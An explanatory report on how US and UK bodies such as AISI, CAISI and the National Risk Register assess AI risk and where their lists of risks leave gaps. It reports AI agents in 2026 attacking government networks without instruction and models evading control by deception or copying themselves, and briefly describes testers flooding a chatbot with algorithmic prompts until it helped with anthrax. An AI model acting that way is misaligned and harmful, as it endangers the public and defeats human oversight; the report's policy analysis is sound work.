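# How the US and UK Governments Assess AI Risks, and What Their Assessments Miss

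## Who assesses AI risk in Washington and London, and what an assessment is

Governments assess AI risk by estimating what harm AI systems could do to a country's people, infrastructure and security, how likely each harm is, and how bad it would be. The United States and the United Kingdom began doing this in an organised way in 2023, when each founded an institute to test the most capable AI models. Both institutes have since changed their names, and intelligence agencies, nuclear laboratories, emergency planners, regulators and public auditors have taken on parts of the work. The risks they assess range from fraud and cyberattacks to AI systems one day acting outside human control. Private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the models, and governments depend largely on their cooperation to test models before release.

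### Risk and its parts

Risk combines the likelihood of an event with its impact, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose one kind of cyberattack has a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given year and would cost £50 million, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would cost £5 billion. The expected loss is £5 million a year for both, but a government would prepare for them quite differently because it can absorb the first and would have to declare an emergency over the second. This is a good reason to score likelihood and impact separately.

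A model that can find flaws in software illustrates what goes into those two numbers. Anthropic announced one, Mythos, in April 2026 but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Finding flaws is a capability, something the model can do whoever uses it. It creates a hazard, a source of possible harm, once a criminal can use the model or the model runs unsupervised with access to networks. A vulnerability is a weakness in the target, such as a hospital server with an unrepaired flaw. Harm is the damage a successful attack does, such as cancelled appointments or stolen records.

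The same AI capability can raise or lower risk. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in October 2026 that frontier AI had helped two government pilots find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities, as The Tribune reported in *Build machines that serve us*. He added that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix an identified weakness from 50 days to eight. Attackers then have less time to exploit the weakness, so the risk falls even though the models are no less capable.

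To estimate the likelihood of harm, an assessor has to consider four steps. A hostile person must get the model to help, decide to attack, succeed against real defences, and do damage before anyone intervenes. If each step had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be one in sixteen. Tests of the model provide evidence about the first and third steps, but very little about the second, which is a question for intelligence agencies, or the fourth, which depends on whoever runs the system under attack.

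### Two ways of sorting risks

Near-term risks are harms that are already occurring or that present AI systems could cause. Long-term risks depend on systems more capable than today's, or build up over many years. Risks to society and risks to national security can each be near-term or long-term.

In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham thought its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though investigations were still under way, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Such an attack is a near-term risk to national security. A recruitment tool that marks down applicants from one ethnic group does near-term harm to society. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, is a long-term risk to national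 security. The loss of paid work over decades, as machines take over one occupation after another, would be a long-term risk to society.

Recursive self-improvement counts as a long-term risk because it depends on systems that do not yet exist, but it may not be far off. The directors of the UK's testing institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

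### Evaluations, assessments and frontier models

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model a task and tools, run it repeatedly, record how often it succeeds and, where they can, compare the result with a skilled person's. One British test, as The New York Times described it, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Testers can also track results across generations of models. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

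Other evaluations test safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The New York Times watched British testers ask a chatbot for help in making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. This kind of test measures how much work a hostile user must do to get at a capability the model already has.

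An assessment combines test results from evaluations with evidence about who can obtain the model, who would want to misuse it, what is exposed and how much damage would follow, and it ends in a judgement about risk. A government can have excellent evaluations and still lack an assessment if nobody has examined what is exposed, such as a hospital's servers.

Both institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A finding about a closed model may therefore apply within months to an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded it.

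There is no agreed public threshold for what counts as a frontier model either. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a secret benchmark for deciding which models qualify, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers who join the voluntary scheme can ask whether a model they are still building is likely to qualify.

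### London

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is Britain's main AI testing body. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them. That November, he announced the creation of the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

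The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. DSIT, its parent department at the time, said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year. The institute has over 100 technical staff.

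In July 2026, responsibility for AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and Cabinet. Burnham became prime minister on the 20th and broke up DSIT two days later, and the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the use of AI in public services (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI's website still lists it under DSIT. The reorganisation also set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, and Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). The Cabinet Office had long been involved in risk assessment, because it compiles the national assessment that covers AI alongside floods and pandemics.

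The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is the national technical authority for cyber security, including that of AI. The NCSC is concerned with who is attacking networks and how to defend them, while AISI studies what a model can do to a network. The NCSC has warned that Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

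Neither body handles the biased recruitment tool. Regulators deal with such cases under the laws of their own fields, including Ofcom for online services, the Financial Conduct Authority for finance and the data-protection regulator for personal information. Unlike AISI, they have legal powers, but each covers AI only within its own field. Since DSIT's end, the business department has handled policy on AI regulation and the culture department has handled online safety and disinformation, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The minister responsible for testing AI therefore now works in a different department from the ministers responsible for most of the rules on it.

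### Washington

The American counterpart has had three names. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. President Trump set aside Biden's AI policy in a January 2025 order, which he cited in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation still appears on its web page.

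The third name comes from an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the date given by Space.com in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition has not changed, as Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The NIST draft on "SI-Driven Uplift", open for comment until February 2027, is therefore about ordinary AI. It concerns how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than without it.

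CAISI's job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for hidden backdoors. In addition, it serves as industry's main point of contact in government and defends American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Those two roles are awkward for a body that has to deliver unwelcome test results. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

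CAISI has done this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns lost the directorship within days in April 2026, reportedly over his past employment at Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. CAISI is still formally part of NIST, but its line of command has been moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an unnamed official's description of a plan for three senior staff to report to presidential advisers.

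The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce provides expertise that a small centre cannot hold on its own, especially on nuclear weapons. The institute founded the taskforce on 20 November 2024 and chairs it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 staff from more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop tests and assess risks, and can work on models in classified settings.

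The members have different roles. The NSA, part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. Since June 2026 it has also been responsible for judging new models against the secret frontier benchmark. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Ten of the laboratories joined at the start. Homeland Security contributes CISA, which handles security for civilian federal networks and for infrastructure such as power and water.

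The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is outside this group, audits federal agencies for Congress and does not test models. It checks whether departments have carried out the assessments that laws and presidential orders require, and how well. It then recommends corrections, which the departments may decline to make.

| Date | Country | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US | Biden's executive order creates the US AI Safety Institute | MeriTalk |
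| November 2023 | UK | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute | The New York Times |
| 20 November 2024 | US | The US institute founds TRAINS | NIST |
| 23 January 2025 | US | Trump sets aside Biden's AI policy | White House |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | DSIT |
| 3 June 2025 | US | The US institute becomes CAISI | MeriTalk |
| April to July 2026 | US | CAISI loses two directors; NIST's head takes over as acting director | MeriTalk |
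| June 2026 | US | The NSA gains the task of judging which models are frontier models | heise online |
| 22 July 2026 | UK | Burnham breaks up DSIT; AISI goes to the Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office |
| 29 September 2026 | US | Trump orders agencies to say "Super Intelligence" | Giella |
| By 12 October 2026 | US | CAISI becomes CAISSI; a plan emerges for senior staff to report to the White House | CNA |
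| 30 November 2026 | UK | Burnham announces an AI Cabinet Committee with himself in the chair | 10 Downing Street |

### Testers without legal powers

Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. AISI does not approve or ban models (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*). It also cannot legally compel a company to hand one over, a weakness that *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses. Its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards. ABC News contrasted this with American car safety, where a federal agency crashes the cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards.

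Governments can still act against a model by other means. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the ban.

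## Choosing which risks to assess

The risks a government chooses to assess determine which tests its institutes build and which specialists they hire, so a risk it leaves out usually goes unexamined, however good the testing is. The US and UK governments have each set out their chosen risks in a series of orders, plans and founding documents since 2023, rather than in a single list, and those risks have changed with presidents and ministers.

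### Six mandates compared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), listed many harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation and the displacement of workers. It gave a shorter list of dangers in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security. Such a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. Developers of these models had to report their safety-test results. Until officials set a more precise threshold, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it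 was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

A year later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25, turned the short list into assignments. The US institute was to lead unclassified tests of whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also to test "system autonomy", including whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour by itself, and to address discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression "as appropriate". Divyansh Kaushik, a consultant on technology and national security, told FedScoop that the memorandum took a "very, very broad view of national security".

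President Trump revoked Order 14110 on the day he took office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out CAISI's remit, which focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and also covers foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The administration's AI Action Plan, released a month later and reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), adds nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons to the risks to be tested and assigns work on jobs and deepfakes to other agencies.

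Britain's first list was about as broad as Biden's. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four areas for early evaluation: abilities that malicious people could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily correct or stop them. When DSIT narrowed the institute's remit to security risks in February 2025, its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee.

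| Risk | Order 14110 (US, Oct 2023) | NSM-25 (US, Oct 2024) | CAISI remit (US, June 2025) | AI Action Plan (US, July 2025) | Founding remit (UK, Nov 2023) | "Security" remit (UK, Feb 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign models | Partly: foreigners' training runs on US cloud services | Not among the tests | Yes: adversaries' systems | Yes: Chinese models especially | Not singled out | Yes: models from anywhere |
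| Loss of control | Yes: evading control by deception | Yes: "system autonomy" | Not named | Partly: research on controlling AI | Yes | Partly: in Kyle's letter |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes, "as appropriate" | No | No | Yes | Excluded |
| Jobs | Yes | No | No | Yes: a research hub | In the foreword only | No |
| Information and persuasion | Yes: disinformation | Partly: impersonation, misleading images | Partly: foreign influence | Partly: Chinese propaganda, faked evidence in court | Yes | Not named |

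Hacking and biological and chemical weapons appear in all six mandates. Both countries dropped discrimination in 2025. DSIT explicitly ruled it out, while CAISI's remit does not mention it. CAISI's list of risks follows the words "such as", so its staff may test for loss of control, but the remit does not require them to.

The Action Plan also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

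### What officials weigh when they write a list

With few staff, assessing more risks means assessing each in less depth. The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers by its third progress report and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. Splitting the 23 evenly would have put about six on each of its four areas. Effects on society alone covered psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias and trust in institutions. The institute still tried to cover that area, and recruited Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead the work.

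Officials also have to decide how much proof they need before a risk goes on the list. CAISI's word "demonstrable" sets a high bar. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by having it find some, but they can't demonstrate in the same way that a future model will escape human control. They can only look for warning signs, such as a model deceiving its operators or copying itself to other machines. Britain's founding remit set a lower bar because the institute's mission was to minimise surprise. In the remit's foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, acknowledged that some of the risks were contentious, but the institute took them on anyway. Order 14110 likewise required the Department of Energy to build tools to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI's capabilities.

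Governments that wait for proof of a danger before building a test will start late, because models keep improving while testers build the test. Testing for plausible dangers lets them start earlier, but some of those dangers will never arrive. The Action Plan partly avoids this choice by treating risks found in American models as a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have, since American companies lead. This works for hacking and weapons, where the worry is who gets the ability next, but it helps less with dangers that no model has yet shown.

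A third decision is whether to do the work in-house or give it to another agency. The 2024 memorandum answered this most clearly. The institute would do the unclassified testing, the NSA would run classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the Department of Energy would lead on nuclear and radiological risks, completing a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Homeland Security would supply threat information on biology and chemistry. People with the right clearances would handle the secrets, but every agency that tested models had to send its results to the institute within 30 days.

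The UK institute's founding document makes a related argument that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge, and that the institute should do research that others cannot or will not do. This is a reason for the institute to assess weapons risks and leave bias to others, since a university can study bias without access to secrets, but only if someone else does study it.

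### The dispute over the two renamings

Kyle told the committee that a narrower list would let AISI focus on the most serious risks, while his department dealt with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports remedies for discrimination. He pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. The organisers of the 2023 Bletchley summit had divided the risks in much the same way. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and noted that bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on other harms.

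Accounts differ on whether the British institute's focus changed. Kyle said in the announcement that AISI's work would stay the same, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Yet the launch statement in PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to 'prevent surprise from unexpected advances'* included a promise to explore "all the risks", with bias and misinformation as examples. Summerfield's appointment suggests that the institute intended to do this. The testing for weapons and hacking continued, so Kyle and Hogarth were right about most of the work, but the remit lost much of one of its four areas.

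Lutnick's argument in Washington was more political. He said that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, though he gave no example in his statement. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

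Both readings have some support. The best evidence that a narrow list lasts longer is that tests for hacking and weapons survived the change of president, while Order 14110, which tied them to civil rights and labour policy, did not. The administration renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its own directives, and CAISI added Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind in May 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, put the section on national security evaluations first among the parts he welcomed. Carvao's reading fits what was dropped, since CAISI's remit does not cover discrimination and does not name loss of control.

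Staffing is another reason to narrow the list. The Action Plan prioritizes recruiting leading AI researchers to federal agencies so that evaluations stay up to date, and each area added to the list leaves fewer of the researchers they hire for the others.

The main drawback of narrowing the range of risks is that nobody is left responsible for assessing some harms. Kyle did say where work on bias would move, but that work supports people who develop remedies and doesn't test each new frontier model. Now that his department has been broken up, even that support depends on which of its successors took it on.

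The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) raised a separate objection, warning that frontier AI systems have cyber vulnerabilities that themselves threaten national security. The research group took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to using these systems in defence. If the group is right, a list of what enemies and criminals might do with AI could miss a security risk that the government creates by adopting it.

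### How the lists changed in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Britain was under pressure to widen its list of risks again. Reports had accumulated of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, behaving unpredictably and attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The agents came from American laboratories. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described British legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm AI was already doing. Its examples of existing harm included damage to mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting.

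The government responded on 12 October with the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the rules around it, to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. The NCSC and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Officials would also look at how to identify and report near misses.

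Most of this is a promise to consider measures. Loss of control was already in AISI's founding remit, and Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves". Now the NCSC and the officials who write rules for essential services have to think about loss of control too. The October measures do not bring back discrimination as a risk to assess.

Narayan has offered a reason to leave the risk of superintelligence to others. He told an audience at the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law stands in the way. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan overstated the legal position. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on building such a system in Britain would do little to stop one built in California from reaching a British hospital's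 network.

In Washington, the list of risks shrank with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. He had called off the signing of a broader version in May, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The order is almost entirely about hacking and leaves out biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, jobs and discrimination, though CAISI's remit still covers the weapons. Under the text the White House issued, the secret benchmark for frontier models measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattack.

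Three days later Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This removed the written division of labour between the institute, the NSA and the Department of Energy, along with the instruction to test models for autonomy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the new policy as putting speed of adoption before cautious governance. The replacement's requirement that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" covers only the AI that defence and intelligence agencies adopt. The 2024 memorandum had treated the agencies' own AI as a separate job from testing the models that companies release to the public. Agencies can continue testing those public models without a presidential instruction, and a classified annex may restore part of what was removed.

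Some of the pressure on the US government to assess more risks comes from the president's own party. On 13 May Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to five senior officials that the discussion had to go "well beyond cyber". He asked how the government would assess models for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). Order 14409, signed 20 days later, does not address either risk.

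### Signs that a list is failing

One way to find gaps is to ask which official would have to answer for a given harm. It is hard to name one for loss of control in a publicly released American model, because CAISI's remit does not mention the risk, the NSA's benchmark measures hacking, and the June memorandum deals with the government's own systems. Britain has a similar gap for bias in frontier models, which falls outside AISI's focus and which no single regulator covers.

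Two departments could also both report on "control" without noticing that they were counting different things. The June memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The Cabinet Office describes loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight, and Order 14110 counted only evasion "through means of deception or obfuscation". An agent that openly ignored an instruction to stop would count as a control failure under the first definition and probably the second, but not under the third, because it deceived nobody. If an agent did damage because its operator never set up any monitoring, only the first definition would clearly apply.

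"Security" also has different meanings. In the June memorandum, "AI security" means protecting AI systems from attack or failure, but in AISI's name "security" mainly means protecting the country from what people do with AI. In Order 14110, "bias" meant unequal treatment in hiring, housing and health care, but the Action Plan uses it to mean political slant in the models the government buys.

Another warning sign is a list of risks that changes without new evidence about them. Kyle cited rising capabilities as a reason to do more on security, and that does justify adding staff there. But neither he nor Lutnick cited any finding that discrimination by AI had become less common or less harmful.

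The agent attacks of 2026 point to a gap that is harder to see, because every list includes hacking. Hacking tests measure whether a model can break into a network when someone tells it to. A government that lists hacking but not loss of control has no test for whether a model will do so without being told, which is the question the reported attacks raise.

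## Ranking AI among national dangers

Governments have to weigh AI risks against floods, pandemics and war because the same money and emergency planners must cover them all. Britain publishes its comparison in the National Risk Register, which plots dozens of dangers on one chart. The United States has no established equivalent, although Congress ordered a study of global catastrophes that covered both AI and nuclear war. Intelligence agencies and government scientists also publish forecasts, and several are now old enough to check against what happened.

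### How Britain scores a danger

The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The department or other public body responsible for each risk scores it, and experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the scores.

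The department starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of an event after discarding the highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). In the river-flooding scenario, a two-week flood in a large urban area cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that without such a scenario for every risk, officials might compare the best case for one danger with the worst case for another.

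The assessment of a risk depends heavily on which scenario the department writes. Until 2023 the pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza, and officials expected a flu plan to overlap considerably with plans for other diseases that spread by the same route. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that after Covid-19 the government began to use several varied scenarios for a single risk.

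The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and the estimate comes from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious acts such as terrorism and cyberattacks, it is two years because those threats change faster. For these acts, officials assess the attacker's intent, the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into one percentage. AI can increase capability by helping people to hack, and it can increase or reduce vulnerability.

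Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, lost services, economic damage and harm to international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine them into an overall score. The 2025 edition gives these examples of what the scores mean, and the 2026 edition uses the same likelihood bands.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
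| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each band on the likelihood scale represents a probability about five times that of the band below it, and each band on the deaths scale starts at about five times as many deaths. A danger one band higher on both scales therefore has roughly 25 times the expected deaths.

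The top likelihood score starts at only 25 per cent because every event in the register is fairly improbable. This makes the scores easy to misread. An event can score 5 out of 5 for likelihood and still count as "unlikely" on the "yardstick", the standard set of probability terms that British intelligence analysts use, where "unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent.

The 2026 chart places some familiar dangers as follows.

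| Danger | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 4 | 5 |
| Failure of water infrastructure | 4 | 5 |
| Terrorist attack in a public place | 5 | 4 |
| Coastal, river or surface-water flooding | 3 | 4 |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | 3 | 4 |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure, averaged | 4 | 3 |
| AI | Not scored | Not scored |

These scores are less certain than they look on a chart. The 2025 edition gave a failure of the water supply an impact score of 1, the lowest possible. A year later it scored 5, the highest, because further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. Since closer study can change a score this much, a first score for an AI disaster would need a very wide margin of error.

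The register can chart a risk even when its likelihood and impact are very uncertain. One new risk in 2026 is "digital resilience failure", a mass IT outage like the one that a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in July 2024. Its likelihood ranges from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent and its impact from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

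To keep details secret, the government also groups its most sensitive risks and plots only the average of each group, so cyberattacks on infrastructure appear as a single point. If five attacks had impact scores of 5, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the public would see a 3 and not know that one of them could be catastrophic.

### Where AI appears in the British system

AI entered the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) gave it a few paragraphs among the "chronic" risks, which are long-running pressures that gradually do harm. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a bombing. Only acute risks appear on the chart. The 2025 edition and the guide to the 2026 edition also name AI as a chronic risk.

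AI now affects the chart indirectly, because officials updating a score must give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make acute events worse. The 2026 guide uses cyberattacks as its example, since AI can automate them, speed them up and open them to less skilled people. That edition added attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, each with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over two years and a moderate impact, which could mean up to 200 deaths. When it was published, Darren Jones, chief secretary to the prime minister, said AI offered criminals new ways to carry out cyberattacks (Defence Online, 2026). The scores do not show how much of the danger comes from AI, so a reader cannot tell how much they would change if models improved.

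The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It describes 26 pressures, from climate change to skills shortages, and gives none a likelihood score, because the government judged that probabilities work less well for continuous, system-wide pressures. Officials instead reviewed the published evidence, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped which risks would make others worse.

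The entry on AI focuses on frontier models. It covers biased decisions, stolen or misused data, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation, job losses and the resulting loss of income tax. It links AI to two acute risks in the register: cyberattacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second link is there because frontier AI might help someone design a bioweapon. The longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an AI arms race. The entry omits loss of control. Ministers planned to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which can run until 2029.

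An MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office that the government kept all risks under review and that AI already featured as a chronic risk. The guide published that July does not mention loss of control.

There is a reasonable case for leaving AI off the chart. The government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, instead of trying to list every possible cause. It builds stockpiles and response teams that work whatever the cause. A hospital in a blackout needs a generator whether a storm, a hostile state or a runaway AI agent cut the supply. On this view, AI doesn't need its own entry if someone keeps the entries it affects up to date.

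That argument works well for recovery but less well for containment. Engineers can repair a power line once the storm has passed, but an AI agent could still be attacking the network while they work. The government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response, and such an attack would fit that definition. Classing all of AI as a chronic risk therefore puts at least one AI danger in the wrong document, and the document on acute risks does not discuss it.

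Scoring that danger would still be difficult. The method for malicious risks starts with an attacker's intent, and an agent that breaks into a network without being told to may have no attacker behind it. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in an October 2025 speech that AI might never "mean" harm but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. He included autonomous systems that evade human control among the future risks MI5 was studying. Officials could use the method for accidents instead, but it relies on data and modelling, and there is little history of such events to model. The time window would also change. An AI agent's attack on a water company falls under the two-year window if a criminal ordered it, but would presumably fall under the five-year window if the agent acted alone.

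### What the time window does to a growing risk

The choice of window matters little if a danger stays constant but a lot if it is growing. Suppose the chance of a severe AI incident is 1 per cent each year. The chance of having none in five years is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 per cent. The chance of at least one is therefore 4.9 per cent, which scores 3 for likelihood.

Now suppose the chance doubles every year, from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The chance of no incident over the five years is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 72 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 28 per cent, which scores 5. Both cases look identical in the first year, and an official who assumed the first year's figure would stay the same would place the danger two bands too low.

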